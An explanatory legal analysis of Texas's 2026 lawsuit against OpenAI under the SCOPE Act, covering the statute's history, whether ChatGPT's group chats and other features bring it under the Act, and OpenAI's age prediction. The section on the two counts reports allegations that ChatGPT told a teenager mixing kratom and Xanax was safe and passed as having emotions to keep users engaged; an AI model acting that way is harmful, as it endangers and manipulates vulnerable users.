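# Texas's SCOPE Act claims against OpenAI: age verification and parental controls in ChatGPT

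## The lawsuit and the law behind it

The *Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act* is a Texas law on how websites and apps must treat users under 18. The legislature passed it in 2023 as House Bill 18 (H.B. 18), and its rules for online services took effect on September 1, 2024. Companies covered by the law must ask new users their age. Once they know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps such as collecting less data and giving parents a way to supervise the account. On October 23, 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that it violated this law and the state's general law against deceptive business practices. No court is known to have ruled on these allegations.

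### The parties and the state of the case

Paxton filed the suit in the district court of Collin County, north of Dallas. The defendants are Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and several OpenAI companies. According to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026), the suit names six companies, and the petition (the document that opens a civil case in a Texas state court) is 67 pages long.

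News reports of the suit do not name the six defendants, but an earlier case gives some idea of who they might be. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), and eight more states sued the company on October 14. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists five OpenAI defendants: OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI Global, OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Holdings. Texas may have named the same five and one more, but this is a guess.

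In *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, Smalley (2026) called the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. Texas wants him to answer for his own decisions and public statements. The petition opens with a 2015 remark that Texas attributes to him, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime.

Private lawyers represent the state, as they do in much of Paxton's litigation against technology companies. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) names two of them, Ashley Keller and Tony Buzbee. Buzbee defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment proceedings. Keller's firm, Keller Postman, was also Florida's outside counsel in the June case, and the two states' filings share some wording.

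OpenAI did not immediately respond when Klibanoff asked for comment on the day of the filing. By October 26, a spokesperson had told Smalley in a statement that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and that it wants to work with Texas and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company." The company did not respond in the statement to any specific allegation about minors. It had been a little more specific about the eight suits of October 14, when, according to Radar Digital, it pointed to its parental controls and its protections for different age groups, and conceded that no safety system is perfect.

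News coverage of the case up to early December 2026 seems to stop at the filing, with no report of an answer from OpenAI, a move to federal court, a hearing or a ruling. Some of these steps may have happened without being reported. A defendant in a Texas court normally has three to four weeks to answer after being served, and 30 days to try to move the case to federal court, so both deadlines may have passed.

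Paxton was the Republican nominee for the U.S. Senate when he sued, eleven days before the election. Klibanoff reported that Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, was backing Paxton's campaign. Paxton's term as attorney general ends in January 2027, and whoever wins the November 2026 election for that office will inherit the case.

### The two counts

The first count, brought under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer-protection law, concerns whether ChatGPT behaves as OpenAI marketed it. *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the main allegations and quotes the petition at length. Texas alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, failed to warn people of its dangers, and let it pass for something with human emotions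 so that users would trust it and keep talking. Texas also alleges that OpenAI offered content unsuitable for children without adequate age checks. As evidence of harm, the state's lawyers cite deaths that are already the subject of other lawsuits. They include the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. The lawyers also cite the deaths of victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Texas alleges that both attackers had consulted or talked at length with ChatGPT beforehand.

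The second count is under the SCOPE Act. Bot Mutiny quotes Texas as alleging that people who use ChatGPT without paying meet "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever." Paying subscribers allegedly have to give their age, but Texas says OpenAI has no way to check it. The state also alleges that OpenAI neither asks for nor verifies any information about a supposed parent's identity or relationship to the child, and that it fails to give parents the tools the Act requires, such as a way to limit the sharing or sale of a child's personal information.

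The sentence about gatekeeping had already appeared in Florida's earlier complaint, which News From The States quoted. Florida's claims were different, however. Gold reported in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children* that the state accused OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence and breaches of product liability law. The complaint that a company never checked anyone's age fits a negligence case more naturally than a SCOPE Act case, because the Act requires most companies it covers to ask for a user's age but not to check it.

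The two counts overlap. A violation of the SCOPE Act counts as a deceptive trade practice, and the attorney general's consumer protection division enforces it through the DTPA, which also provides the penalties Texas wants, up to $10,000 per violation. Under the first count, which relies on the DTPA alone, Texas has to show that OpenAI misled people or otherwise dealt with them deceptively. The SCOPE Act adds specific duties, so Texas can win on the second count by showing that a duty applied and that OpenAI did not perform it, whatever the company had told the public. If the SCOPE Act turned out not to apply to ChatGPT, the state could still press its complaints about children under the first count.

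To show how much is at stake for minors, the state's lawyers cite a report by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. According to the report, one in three teenagers uses AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. That figure covers chatbots in general. It does not show how many Texans under 18 use ChatGPT, or how many of them OpenAI knows to be under 18, which is the number that matters for most of the Act's duties.

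### What the legislature wanted

Representative Shelby Slawson carried H.B. 18 in the Texas House and Senator Bryan Hughes carried it in the Senate. The bill's sponsors gave their reasons in a statement of intent, included in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). They aimed the bill at social media and saw a strong connection between children's unrestricted access to it and self-harm, suicide, drug abuse, sexual exploitation and trafficking. They also objected to how much data platforms gather from minors, which they said feeds addictive algorithms and manipulative advertising. They considered parents "increasingly powerless" against the companies.

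This is why the law's title includes "parental empowerment." The original bill would have gone further, barring companies from entering into an agreement with a known minor without a parent's consent. That rule was gone by the time the Senate committee reported its version in mid-May 2023. Under the law as enacted, a 15-year-old can open an account without anyone's permission, but the company may not share or sell her personal information, collect her precise location, show her targeted advertising or let her buy things through the service. Only a parent whom the company has verified can lift those limits.

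The Senate made other parts of the bill stricter. The committee's version listed optional measures for keeping harmful content away from minors, such as filtering, human review and keyword databases. The final text makes seven of them compulsory. It also lets parents limit the time a child spends on a service, in addition to monitoring it as the committee's version allowed. The Senate broadened the Act's coverage by dropping a requirement that connecting users be a "primary function" of the service.

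The legislature passed the bill by wide margins. The House first approved it on April 26, 2023, by 125 votes to 20. The Senate passed an amended version on May 23 by 31 to 0, and the House accepted the amendments five days later by 120 to 21. Judges have since blocked parts of the Act, and Paxton has been suing technology companies under what remains, according to the Texas Tribune's (2026) report on a suit he brought in May against the chat platform Discord.

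The SCOPE Act was written with little thought of chatbots. It mentions artificial intelligence only once, between film and mobile devices in a long list of media whose effects on minors a legislative committee must study. Still, the Act defines a digital service very broadly, as any website, application, program or software that collects or processes personal identifying information and has an Internet connection. A digital service provider is whoever owns or operates such a service and decides why and how it handles that information. OpenAI easily fits that description. But most of the Act applies only to services that also let users interact socially with one another, and it is less clear whether ChatGPT does.

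### Known minors

Under the SCOPE Act, a company's special duties toward a minor begin when the company knows that the user is a minor, whom the Act calls a "known minor." The legislature could have required every company to find out its users' ages, but it chose this milder rule, and most of the Act depends on it.

A company usually acquires this knowledge through age registration, in which it asks people their age before they open an account and does not check the answer. Suppose a 15-year-old in Plano signs up for a service covered by the Act. If she enters her real age, she is a known minor from then until she turns 18. The restrictions on data, purchases and advertising apply to her account, and the company must offer her parents supervision tools. She cannot simply change her age to 19 the next day, because the company may let users change a registered age only after a commercially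 reasonable review.

Now suppose that she enters 19 at the start. The company has asked her age, and nothing in the registration rule requires it to doubt her answer. She is therefore not a known minor, and the special duties do not apply, even though the legislature wrote them for people like her. This is a weakness if the aim is to protect children, but it also means that nobody has to hand over an identity document to open an account.

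If her father tells the company that she is 15, or successfully disputes the age she gave, she becomes a known minor and the law treats the company as having actual knowledge of her age. To supervise her account, he has to become a verified parent, which means the company must verify both his identity and his relationship to her. He can then use the supervision tools, keep or loosen the default restrictions, and ask to see or delete the data the company holds on her. The Act therefore requires more proof from him than from his daughter, who only has to state her age.

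Age verification is a separate duty with a much narrower reach. It requires a provider to check, by a commercially reasonable method, that a user is 18 or older. The duty can apply to any digital service provider, including one whose users never interact, but only if the provider knowingly publishes or distributes material more than a third of which is obscene or is sexual material that Texas criminal law treats as harmful to minors. On a pornography site, for example, the 15-year-old could not get in by typing 19, and the site would have to turn her away altogether.

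The Act is less clear about a company that learns a user's age in some other way. It defines a known minor as a person whom the provider "knows to be a minor." It lists two ways a user becomes a known minor, registration and action by a parent, but does not say they are the only ways. This gap may not matter much for a social network, but people talk to a chatbot about their lives, and many 15-year-olds must have mentioned ninth grade to ChatGPT. Texas could argue that OpenAI knows the age of such a user. OpenAI could reply that a sentence in a chat log is not knowledge under the Act, and that the legislature named registration and parents so that companies would not have to guess.

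## Does the Act cover ChatGPT?

Most of the SCOPE Act applies only to services on which users can meet and talk to one another. Section 509.002(a) sets three conditions, all of which a service must meet to be covered. If ChatGPT fails any of them, OpenAI owes its users under 18 none of the Act's duties on age registration, data, purchases, advertising, harmful content or parental tools. Only section 509.057, which requires providers of largely sexual material to verify users' ages, would remain. Texas could then lose its claim about missing parental tools even if it proved all the facts it alleges.

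An ordinary private conversation with ChatGPT almost certainly does not meet the test. But since November 2025 users have also been able to talk to each other in ChatGPT group chats, which makes whether the Act covers ChatGPT a much closer question.

### OpenAI as a provider

OpenAI is a digital service provider because it operates ChatGPT and decides why and how to handle users' personal information. The Act's rules for online services are in a chapter of the Business and Commerce Code, the Texas Legislature's *Use of Digital Services by Minors* (2023). The chapter defines personal information as any information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person, which includes the email addresses, payment details and very personal conversations that people give ChatGPT.

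The SCOPE Act's duties fall on the provider, and it is less clear that every defendant is one. Each of the OpenAI companies, and Altman, would have to meet every part of the definition. A holding company that only owns shares in the operating company may not. Texas would have to argue that Altman personally operates ChatGPT and decides how it handles data, though the more natural reading is that he manages a company that does. His status as a provider matters less under the first count, because the Texas Supreme Court held in *Miller v. Keyser* (2002) that a company's agent can be personally liable under the DTPA for his own misrepresentations.

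### The three conditions

A covered service is one that:

1. connects users in a way that lets them "socially interact with other users" on it;
2. lets a user create a public or semi-public profile "for purposes of signing into and using" it; and
3. lets a user create or post content that other users can see, for instance on a message board, in a chat room or in a main feed.

The Act does not define "socially interact," "profile" or "semi-public." Its wording closely follows A.B. 587, a 2022 California law on social media companies, but the California test is harder to meet. Unlike the Texas Act, A.B. 587 requires that connecting people socially be a substantial function of the service and that users be able to build a list of their connections.

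The test came late in the bill's history. In *The Scope of Texas' Child Protection Bill Is Too Broad*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the bill as introduced in early 2023 reached "basically any website" that might collect a minor's information, if the operator knew or should have known that the site appealed to minors. Animated characters or teenage slang could be enough to create a presumption that a site was aimed at minors.

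The House removed that language but kept the bill's broad scope. Its version, published by the Texas Legislature in April 2023, applied to anyone who "owns or operates a digital service," with exemptions for groups such as state agencies, banks, small businesses and universities. It had no social-interaction test and would plainly have covered ChatGPT, which had been public for five months.

The Senate then added the three conditions and two exemptions, one for email and direct messaging and one for services that mainly offer news, sports, commerce or the provider's own content. The Texas Legislature's *House Bill 18 Senate Amendments Section-by-Section Analysis* prints the two versions side by side and marks the Senate's floor changes, which include the first and third conditions and both exemptions.

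Each side can use this history. OpenAI can point out that the legislature considered a bill covering every kind of online service and chose to pass a narrower one. Texas can point out that the Senate dropped the words "primary function" from the first condition, so a service can meet that condition even if most people use the service for something else. The two arguments do not really conflict, because OpenAI's is a good reason to exclude a chatbot with no social features, while Texas's is about a service that has some. Texas courts give most weight to the words the legislature enacted, so a court is unlikely to decide the matter on either argument alone.

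### ChatGPT's features

OpenAI introduced the features below between 2022 and 2025. It changes its products often, so Texas would have to prove how each one worked on the relevant dates. The table shows how well each feature, taken alone, meets the three conditions.

| Feature | Social interaction between users | Public or semi-public profile | Content other users can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | No | No | No |
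| Shared link | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Published custom GPT | Doubtful | Arguable | Yes |
| Group chat | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Sora, a separate video app | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A private conversation with ChatGPT does not meet the first condition, even if it is social, because the condition requires interaction with other users and ChatGPT is the service, not one of its users. Texas might argue that such a conversation is social, since it alleges that OpenAI let ChatGPT pass as having human feelings, and it cites a report that a third of teenagers use chatbots for social interaction.

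Shared links, introduced in May 2023, let a user send someone a copy of a conversation. The recipient can read it and continue it in a separate chat, which the sender does not see. For a short time in 2025, users could also make these copies findable through search engines, but OpenAI withdrew the option after reports that personal conversations were appearing in Google results. Shared conversations are content that others can see, but sharing them involves no profile, and any discussion of them has to happen elsewhere.

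Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. Since January 2024 people have been able to publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store, where a builder profile can show the maker's name or website. That looks something like a public profile, and the published GPT is something a user created. But Texas again has difficulty with the first condition, because the GPT Store is more like an app store than a social network. A person who opens someone else's GPT talks to the software and has little contact with the builder beyond leaving a rating.

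Group chats support Texas's case much better. OpenAI tested them in four Asia-Pacific markets, then extended them to free and paying users worldwide on November 20, 2025. According to its announcement, up to 20 people can talk in the same chat, and ChatGPT takes part when it is useful or when someone mentions it. People join through a link and set up a short profile with a name, username and photo. Friends planning a trip in such a chat are interacting socially in any ordinary sense, and everyone in the group can read what the others write, as in a chat room, which is one of the Act's own examples.

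OpenAI's best objection is that people sign in to ChatGPT with an email address or a Google account and make a profile only when they first join a group. The company could argue that such a profile is not "for purposes of signing into and using" ChatGPT. A court seems unlikely to read the Act that literally, because it would then also have to exempt social networks where people sign in with an email address and password. It also doesn't help OpenAI much that only the members of a group see the profile, because the Act covers a "public or semi-public profile," and the obvious meaning of "semi-public" is that only some people can see it. The same phrase appears in a well-known definition of social network sites that the researchers danah boyd and Nicole Ellison published in 2007.

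OpenAI could also argue that an invitation-only group chat is a form of messaging, which section 509.002(b)(9) exempts. But that exemption covers only services that offer nothing beyond email or direct messaging, and ChatGPT offers much more. The exemption may even help Texas, because the legislature would have had little need for it if private messaging already fell outside the three conditions.

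Minors could use group chats from the start. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT limits sensitive content for the whole group if anyone in it is under 18, and that parents can turn the feature off. However, coverage does not depend on whether minors can use a social feature, because the three conditions refer to users in general and to what a service allows them to do. ChatGPT might therefore still be covered if OpenAI barred everyone under 18 from group chats. For the same reason, it does not matter if most people never open a group chat.

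The SCOPE Act took effect on September 1, 2024, more than fourteen months before group chats reached Texas. For that earlier period, the state would have to rely on shared links and custom GPTs, which offer content and perhaps a profile but very little social interaction. A court could therefore find that the Act covers ChatGPT only from November 2025, which would reduce the number of violations for which Texas could seek penalties.

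Sora, the last item in the table, worked as a social network. OpenAI released the app in the United States in September 2025. Users made short videos with AI, posted them to a feed, followed each other and commented, and OpenAI offered parental controls for teenagers' accounts. The company announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora, with the app due to close in April. Sora would have easily met all three conditions, but the published allegations are about ChatGPT. Sora therefore helps Texas only if its coverage under the Act can extend to ChatGPT.

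### One feature or the whole service

If a court finds that group chats meet the three conditions, it then has to decide whether the Act covers only those chats or all of ChatGPT. Most of what Texas complains about happens in private conversations, where teenagers talk to the chatbot about drugs, self-harm or loneliness. Texas might therefore gain very little from winning on the three conditions if the Act covers only group chats.

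The text supports covering the whole service. The conditions apply to a "digital service," which means a website, an application, a program or software. Most people would say that ChatGPT is one application with one account. The legislature wrote in partial coverage where it wanted it. For example, the exemption for employees' data applies only "to the extent that" a provider processes the data for employment purposes. The three conditions contain no such phrase. Splitting up a service would also be awkward, because users register an age for an account and not for a feature.

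OpenAI could answer that "program" and "software" are imprecise terms and that a group chat function is a separate piece of software. But that argument would apply to any part of any social network. Instagram's search page, considered alone, does not let users talk to each other, and it would be strange if the Act stopped applying whenever a teenager opened it.

Texas could also try to argue that Sora brings ChatGPT under the Act. The Act applies to a "digital service provider who provides a digital service that" meets the conditions. Read very literally, this makes a provider subject to the Act once it has one covered service, and some of the duties that follow refer simply to "a digital service." On that reading, the Act would have covered ChatGPT from September 2025 because of Sora, before group chats existed. Google would also have to ask for users' ages and offer parental tools on its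 calculator app because it owns YouTube. The exemptions for messaging and for providers' own content support a narrower reading, since both apply to a provider's "provision of a digital service" of a certain kind. This suggests that the legislature was thinking of one service at a time, and a court would probably consider each service separately too.

### The exemption for a provider's own content

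Even if ChatGPT meets the three conditions, OpenAI can invoke the exemption in section 509.002(b)(10), which is probably its best argument. The exemption covers a service that mainly offers commerce, news, sports or content that its provider has "primarily generated or selected." The service may also let users chat, comment or interact in other ways, so long as this is "incidental to the digital service." The standard example is a newspaper's website with a comment section, which is exempt even though its readers can talk to each other.

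OpenAI's case for the exemption is that people use ChatGPT to get answers, which OpenAI's model generates, and that group chats are a recent extra. Unlike Instagram, ChatGPT would still be useful if users never saw anything other users had written. It seems to fit the phrase "primarily generated" by the provider about as literally as any service could.

One possible reply from Texas is that users generate much of the content themselves, because ChatGPT writes only in response to what they type. OpenAI's terms of use also assign the company's rights in the answers to the user. This is not a strong reply, since someone who asks a question has not written the answer, and OpenAI can only assign rights that it would otherwise have.

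A better reply starts from the word "selected." TikTok's software chooses which videos each person sees. If that counted as selection by the provider, TikTok could claim the exemption, and so could most of the social networks that the legislature had in mind. A court would therefore have to read "selected" more narrowly, perhaps as requiring an editor's decision. Texas could then argue that "generated" should be read similarly, to cover articles or films that a company produces but not text that a model writes afresh for each user and that nobody at OpenAI sees beforehand. OpenAI would respond that ChatGPT differs from TikTok in an important way because its answers don't come from other users.

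Texas could also attack the second part of the exemption by arguing that ChatGPT is a chat service, so its "interactive functionality" is hardly incidental. OpenAI would reply that the words refer to people interacting with each other, as "chat" and "comment" do on a news site. That seems the better reading, because the Act's main test is about interaction between users. The dispute would then be about how important group chats are to ChatGPT. OpenAI presumably knows how many people use them, and Texas could demand those figures. The state could also quote OpenAI's announcement, which presented group chats as the start of ChatGPT becoming a shared space.

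Both sides would be arguing somewhat against their own interests. Texas blames OpenAI for what ChatGPT tells people, so it would not want to say that the content comes from someone else. OpenAI may want to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's information. That defence becomes harder if the company has told a judge that it generates ChatGPT's answers itself.

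Texas has the burden of proving that ChatGPT meets the three conditions, but in Texas courts a party that relies on a statutory exception normally has to prove that the exception applies. Under that rule, if the evidence on whether group chats are incidental were evenly balanced, OpenAI would lose on that issue.

The other exemptions would help OpenAI less. It is not a small business. The state's lawyers, quoted in Bot Mutiny, put its value at over $1.4 trillion. The exemption for employees' data might cover some workplace accounts, but few minors have those. Section 509.002(c) protects a search engine that "solely provides access or connection" to other people's sites, whereas ChatGPT searches the web and writes its own answers.

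The health privacy exemption covers any "business associate" under the federal medical privacy rules, meaning a company that handles patient data for a hospital or insurer. OpenAI signs business associate agreements with health care customers. Because the exemption has no "to the extent that" clause limiting it to this work, the OpenAI company that signs the agreements could argue that it is entirely exempt, even for teenagers' accounts. A judge would probably be reluctant to accept this, since any large technology company could then escape the Act by signing an agreement with one hospital.

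### What courts have said about the definition

No court is known to have decided whether the Act covers a chatbot. In challenges to the Act, federal judges have described its definition of covered services in terms of social media. Two technology trade groups brought *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2024) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas shortly before the Act took effect. On August 30, 2024, Judge Robert Pitman named Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit in that case as services that the Act covers. His later order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2025) repeats that the definition includes standard social media platforms. In the decision on appeal from both orders, also titled *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Douglas (2026) likewise described the Act as a law that "regulates social media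 websites."

Some of Pitman's reasoning in the first order would help OpenAI. He wrote that the Act targets providers "whose primary function is to share and broadcast social speech," and that it favors provider-generated content over user-generated content. He also read "social" to exclude professional interactions. If he was right, ChatGPT is exempt. But he was deciding whether the Act treats some kinds of speech differently from others, a First Amendment question, and had no reason to consider a service that mixes a chatbot with group chats. His reference to "primary function" also fits the exemption better than the first condition, from which the Senate had removed those words. The Collin County court may find his reading persuasive but does not have to follow it.

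The trade groups also argued that the Act was too vague to enforce. A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires or if officials can apply it more or less as they like. NetChoice, one of the two groups, notes that a federal judge in Mississippi had found similar provisions in that state's law to be vague. Douglas recounts that Pitman found the Texas Act's definition of covered providers was not unconstitutionally vague, although he blocked another part of the Act partly for vagueness. The appeals court decided the case on other grounds, without ruling on the constitutional questions, so it left his ruling on the definition unchanged.

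That ruling makes it harder for OpenAI to have the definition thrown out, but it does not settle whether the definition covers ChatGPT, because a law can be clear enough in general and still have difficult cases. The trade groups' members included Meta, Google and Snap, whose main products are obviously social networks or close to it. Courts usually do not let someone whose conduct a law clearly covers argue that it is vague for others. OpenAI, whose main product is a chatbot, could argue that a company like it had no fair warning in 2024 that the Act applied to it. That argument would be weaker for the period after OpenAI added group chats with profiles.

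### How Texas has pleaded coverage

The published accounts of the petition do not report any allegation that ChatGPT meets the three conditions. Bot Mutiny quotes the state's claims about age checks, parents' identities and parental tools, but nothing about group chats or profiles. Smalley does not mention whether the Act covers ChatGPT either. The 67-page petition may well address the question, since reporters writing about deaths and a well-known defendant had little reason to quote a passage on semi-public profiles.

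One published analysis raises this problem: *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a Substack post bylined ChatGPT-6. According to the post, a conventional private conversation with ChatGPT "does not obviously meet those conditions," and section 509.057 is not the main basis of the state's SCOPE Act claims. This is a sensible reading of the statute, but it leaves out group chats, and the post is credited to ChatGPT, the product at issue in the lawsuit.

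If Texas's complaint does not show that ChatGPT users can talk to each other, the wording it shares with the Florida Attorney General's complaint may explain why. Florida's consumer-protection statute applies to businesses generally and has no social-interaction test, so Florida's lawyers did not need to show this, and Texas could not have taken that part from them.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office seems to believe that the Act can apply to chatbots. In December 2024 it announced investigations of Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, and of fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. The announcement cited the SCOPE Act and the state's general data privacy law but did not explain how the SCOPE Act applied to Character.AI. Character.AI is an easier target than OpenAI because a central part of its service is letting users create characters and publish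 them for others to talk to.

A Texas petition does not have to be very detailed, but it must give the other side fair notice of the claim. If it does not, OpenAI can file special exceptions, asking the judge to make the state explain why ChatGPT is a covered service. OpenAI could also ask the court to dismiss the SCOPE Act count as having no basis in law, normally within 60 days of receiving the petition. The judge would decide that motion on the petition alone, assuming the facts in it are true. If Texas has described only private conversations, the count is vulnerable to dismissal, although the state could amend its petition to add group chats. Early dismissal would then be much less likely, because the judge would need evidence to decide whether group chats are incidental to ChatGPT.

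## Age registration, age verification and what ChatGPT checks

The SCOPE Act has two rules about age, registration under section 509.051 and verification under section 509.057, and Texas's complaints about ChatGPT fit neither well. OpenAI asks new account holders for a birth date, and since January 2026 it has also used software to estimate which users are under 18, regardless of the date they gave. If ChatGPT is a covered service, the Act requires OpenAI to ask users their age but not to estimate it. The estimate could still cause OpenAI legal trouble, because Texas may argue that OpenAI knows a user is a minor once its software identifies her as one.

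### Asking for an age and checking it

Under section 509.051, a provider may not "enter into an agreement with a person to create an account" until that person has registered an age. The duty applies when someone opens an account, not when someone merely uses the service. The Texas Legislature used broader words in section 509.052, which limits data collection and purchases under an agreement with a known minor "for access to a digital service." A court would probably conclude that the legislature chose the narrower wording in section 509.051 deliberately, and that a service may let people use it without an account and without asking their age.

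The rule also does not cover accounts opened before September 1, 2024, when the Act took effect, because OpenAI had already made its agreements with those users. ChatGPT had been available for 21 months by then.

Section 509.051(c) requires a "commercially reasonable review process" before a user can change her registered age, but the Act does not define that process. It also does not mention users who avoid the review by opening a second account with a different birth date. However, a person who registers as under 18 is a known minor "to the digital service provider" until her 18th birthday, so the status attaches to the person rather than the account. Under the Act's text, a girl who registers as 15 and then opens a second account as a 19-year-old is still a known minor. To enforce this against OpenAI, Texas would presumably have to show that the company could tell both accounts were hers,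 for example because she used the same phone number.

Section 509.057, the verification rule, is the only part of the Act that keeps minors off a service altogether. A federal judge once blocked Texas from enforcing it, but it would be of little use against OpenAI anyway because of the kind of material it covers.

Only material that is obscene or "harmful" counts toward the section's one-third threshold. The Texas Penal Code defines harmful material as material whose dominant theme appeals to a minor's prurient interest in sex, nudity or excretion. It must also be patently offensive by adult standards of what is suitable for minors, and have no redeeming social value for them. Because this definition covers only sexual material, if ChatGPT told a teenager that he could safely mix kratom and Xanax, as Texas alleges, that answer would not count toward the threshold, even if it was deadly.

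Nothing in the published accounts of the petition suggests that a third of ChatGPT's output is sexual. Altman announced an erotica feature for adults in October 2025, and OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Even with that feature, erotic chats would have to make up a third of all ChatGPT's output, including its answers about homework, coding and cooking, before the section applied. The section covers what a provider publishes or distributes, which most naturally means all of it, though Texas could try counting only one user's conversations because the Act does not say how to measure the third.

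### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI has let people use a basic version of ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, and it does not ask these users for a birth date. Its rules bar children under 13 and, as TechCentral.ie notes, require parental consent for users aged 13 to 17, but logged-out users can start a chat without proving their age or a parent's consent.

Anyone who opens an account has to give a date of birth. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that signing up required only a birth date that put the user's age at 13 or older. Users who give an age between 13 and 17 go straight into a restricted version of the service, which OpenAI relaunched on August 18, 2026, as ChatGPT for Teens.

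For everyone else with an account, OpenAI relies on age prediction, which it introduced on its consumer plans on January 20, 2026, saying that the European Union would follow within weeks. The system estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it considers how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company was still updating in November 2026, adds the general topics the user discusses. OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal gets.

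OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. It also keeps revising its estimates, so an account that has been in the adult version for a year can move into ChatGPT for Teens, even if its owner gave an adult birth date. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify her age, but she can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on without responding.

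Those protections cover much of what Texas complains about. OpenAI says they include less graphic violence, no sexual, romantic or violent role-play, fewer viral challenges and less content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The account also shows no advertising. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should also avoid romantic language with these users, discourage emotional dependence and not imply that it has feelings. A parent with a linked account can manage some of the user's settings.

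An adult whom the software wrongly classes as a minor can prove her age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It compares the selfie with the photo on the ID and checks the date of birth. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or the ID, only a date of birth or an age estimate, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops running age prediction on her account.

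This last step is real age verification, but it works in the opposite direction from the kind Texas seems to want. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* describes it as an appeals process, and adults use it to get restrictions lifted. A 15-year-old whom the software takes for an adult has no reason to use it, and OpenAI does not generally require her to. The help page mentions a separate notice, with a deadline, for users who must verify their age, but does not explain who receives one.

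### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI has not published an error rate for age prediction. Its help page says only that the system "is not perfect."

The only public figure comes from the Journal. The Decoder reports it as a finding that the system had "at times" misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same number without "at times", which makes 12% seem like the system's usual error rate. The phrase could instead refer to one bad test of an early version. Neither account explains how OpenAI measured the rate, how it knew the users' true ages, or whether the sample included teenagers who were easy to classify because they had already given their real age. The figure dates from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI has said it is still improving the system.

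The Decoder combines the rate with an estimate of about 100 million weekly users under 18 and concludes that millions of teenagers could have reached erotic chats. Multiplying the two figures gives 12 million. That probably overstates how many teenagers end up in the adult version, because those who register as 13 to 17 are in ChatGPT for Teens however the software classifies them. But the system relies on account signals, so it probably does nothing for minors who use ChatGPT without logging in.

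Adults are also mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some were getting stuck in the teen version and resented having to give up privacy to leave it. No figure for these errors is public, so it is impossible to say how likely a user placed in the teen version by age prediction is to be a minor.

The share of flagged accounts that really belong to minors depends heavily on how often the software wrongly flags adults. In a made-up example, 1,050 accounts have adult birth dates, but 50 of them belong to minors. If the software misses 12% of the minors, it catches 44. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 1,000 adults, it flags 94 accounts in total, and fewer than half belong to minors. If it wrongly flags only 1% of the adults, 44 of the 54 flagged accounts belong to minors. OpenAI could catch more minors by making the system flag accounts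 more readily, but it would also flag more adults. That may be worthwhile for keeping teenagers away from erotica, but it makes it harder to say that OpenAI knows any particular flagged user is a child.

### What Texas alleges about age checks

In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no gatekeeping or age check "whatsoever" and that the paid version asks users their age without verifying it.

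If the first allegation is about people who use ChatGPT without an account, it is largely accurate, but section 509.051 does not require OpenAI to ask them anything. Texas could argue that logged-out visitors also enter into an agreement by accepting OpenAI's terms of use, but this argument is weak because the agreement is not one to create an account.

If the Act covers ChatGPT and the allegation is about free accounts, it describes a plain violation of section 509.051, but it would be hard to prove. OpenAI describes giving a birth date as part of creating an account and does not distinguish between free and paying users. Subscribers typically open a free account first and upgrade later, so it would be strange if only they had to give an age. The word "whatsoever" is also hard to reconcile with age prediction, which OpenAI had been running for nine months when Texas sued. The wording came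 from Florida's complaint, and Texas's lawyers may not have checked it closely against the Texas statute.

Texas might still find a gap in OpenAI's age registration. The Act has been in force since September 2024, and OpenAI has changed its sign-up process over the years. If people could create accounts without giving an age, for example through a particular phone app, each of those accounts could be a violation. But if the Act covers ChatGPT only from November 2025, when group chats arrived, the evidence now public indicates that OpenAI asked for birth dates throughout the relevant period.

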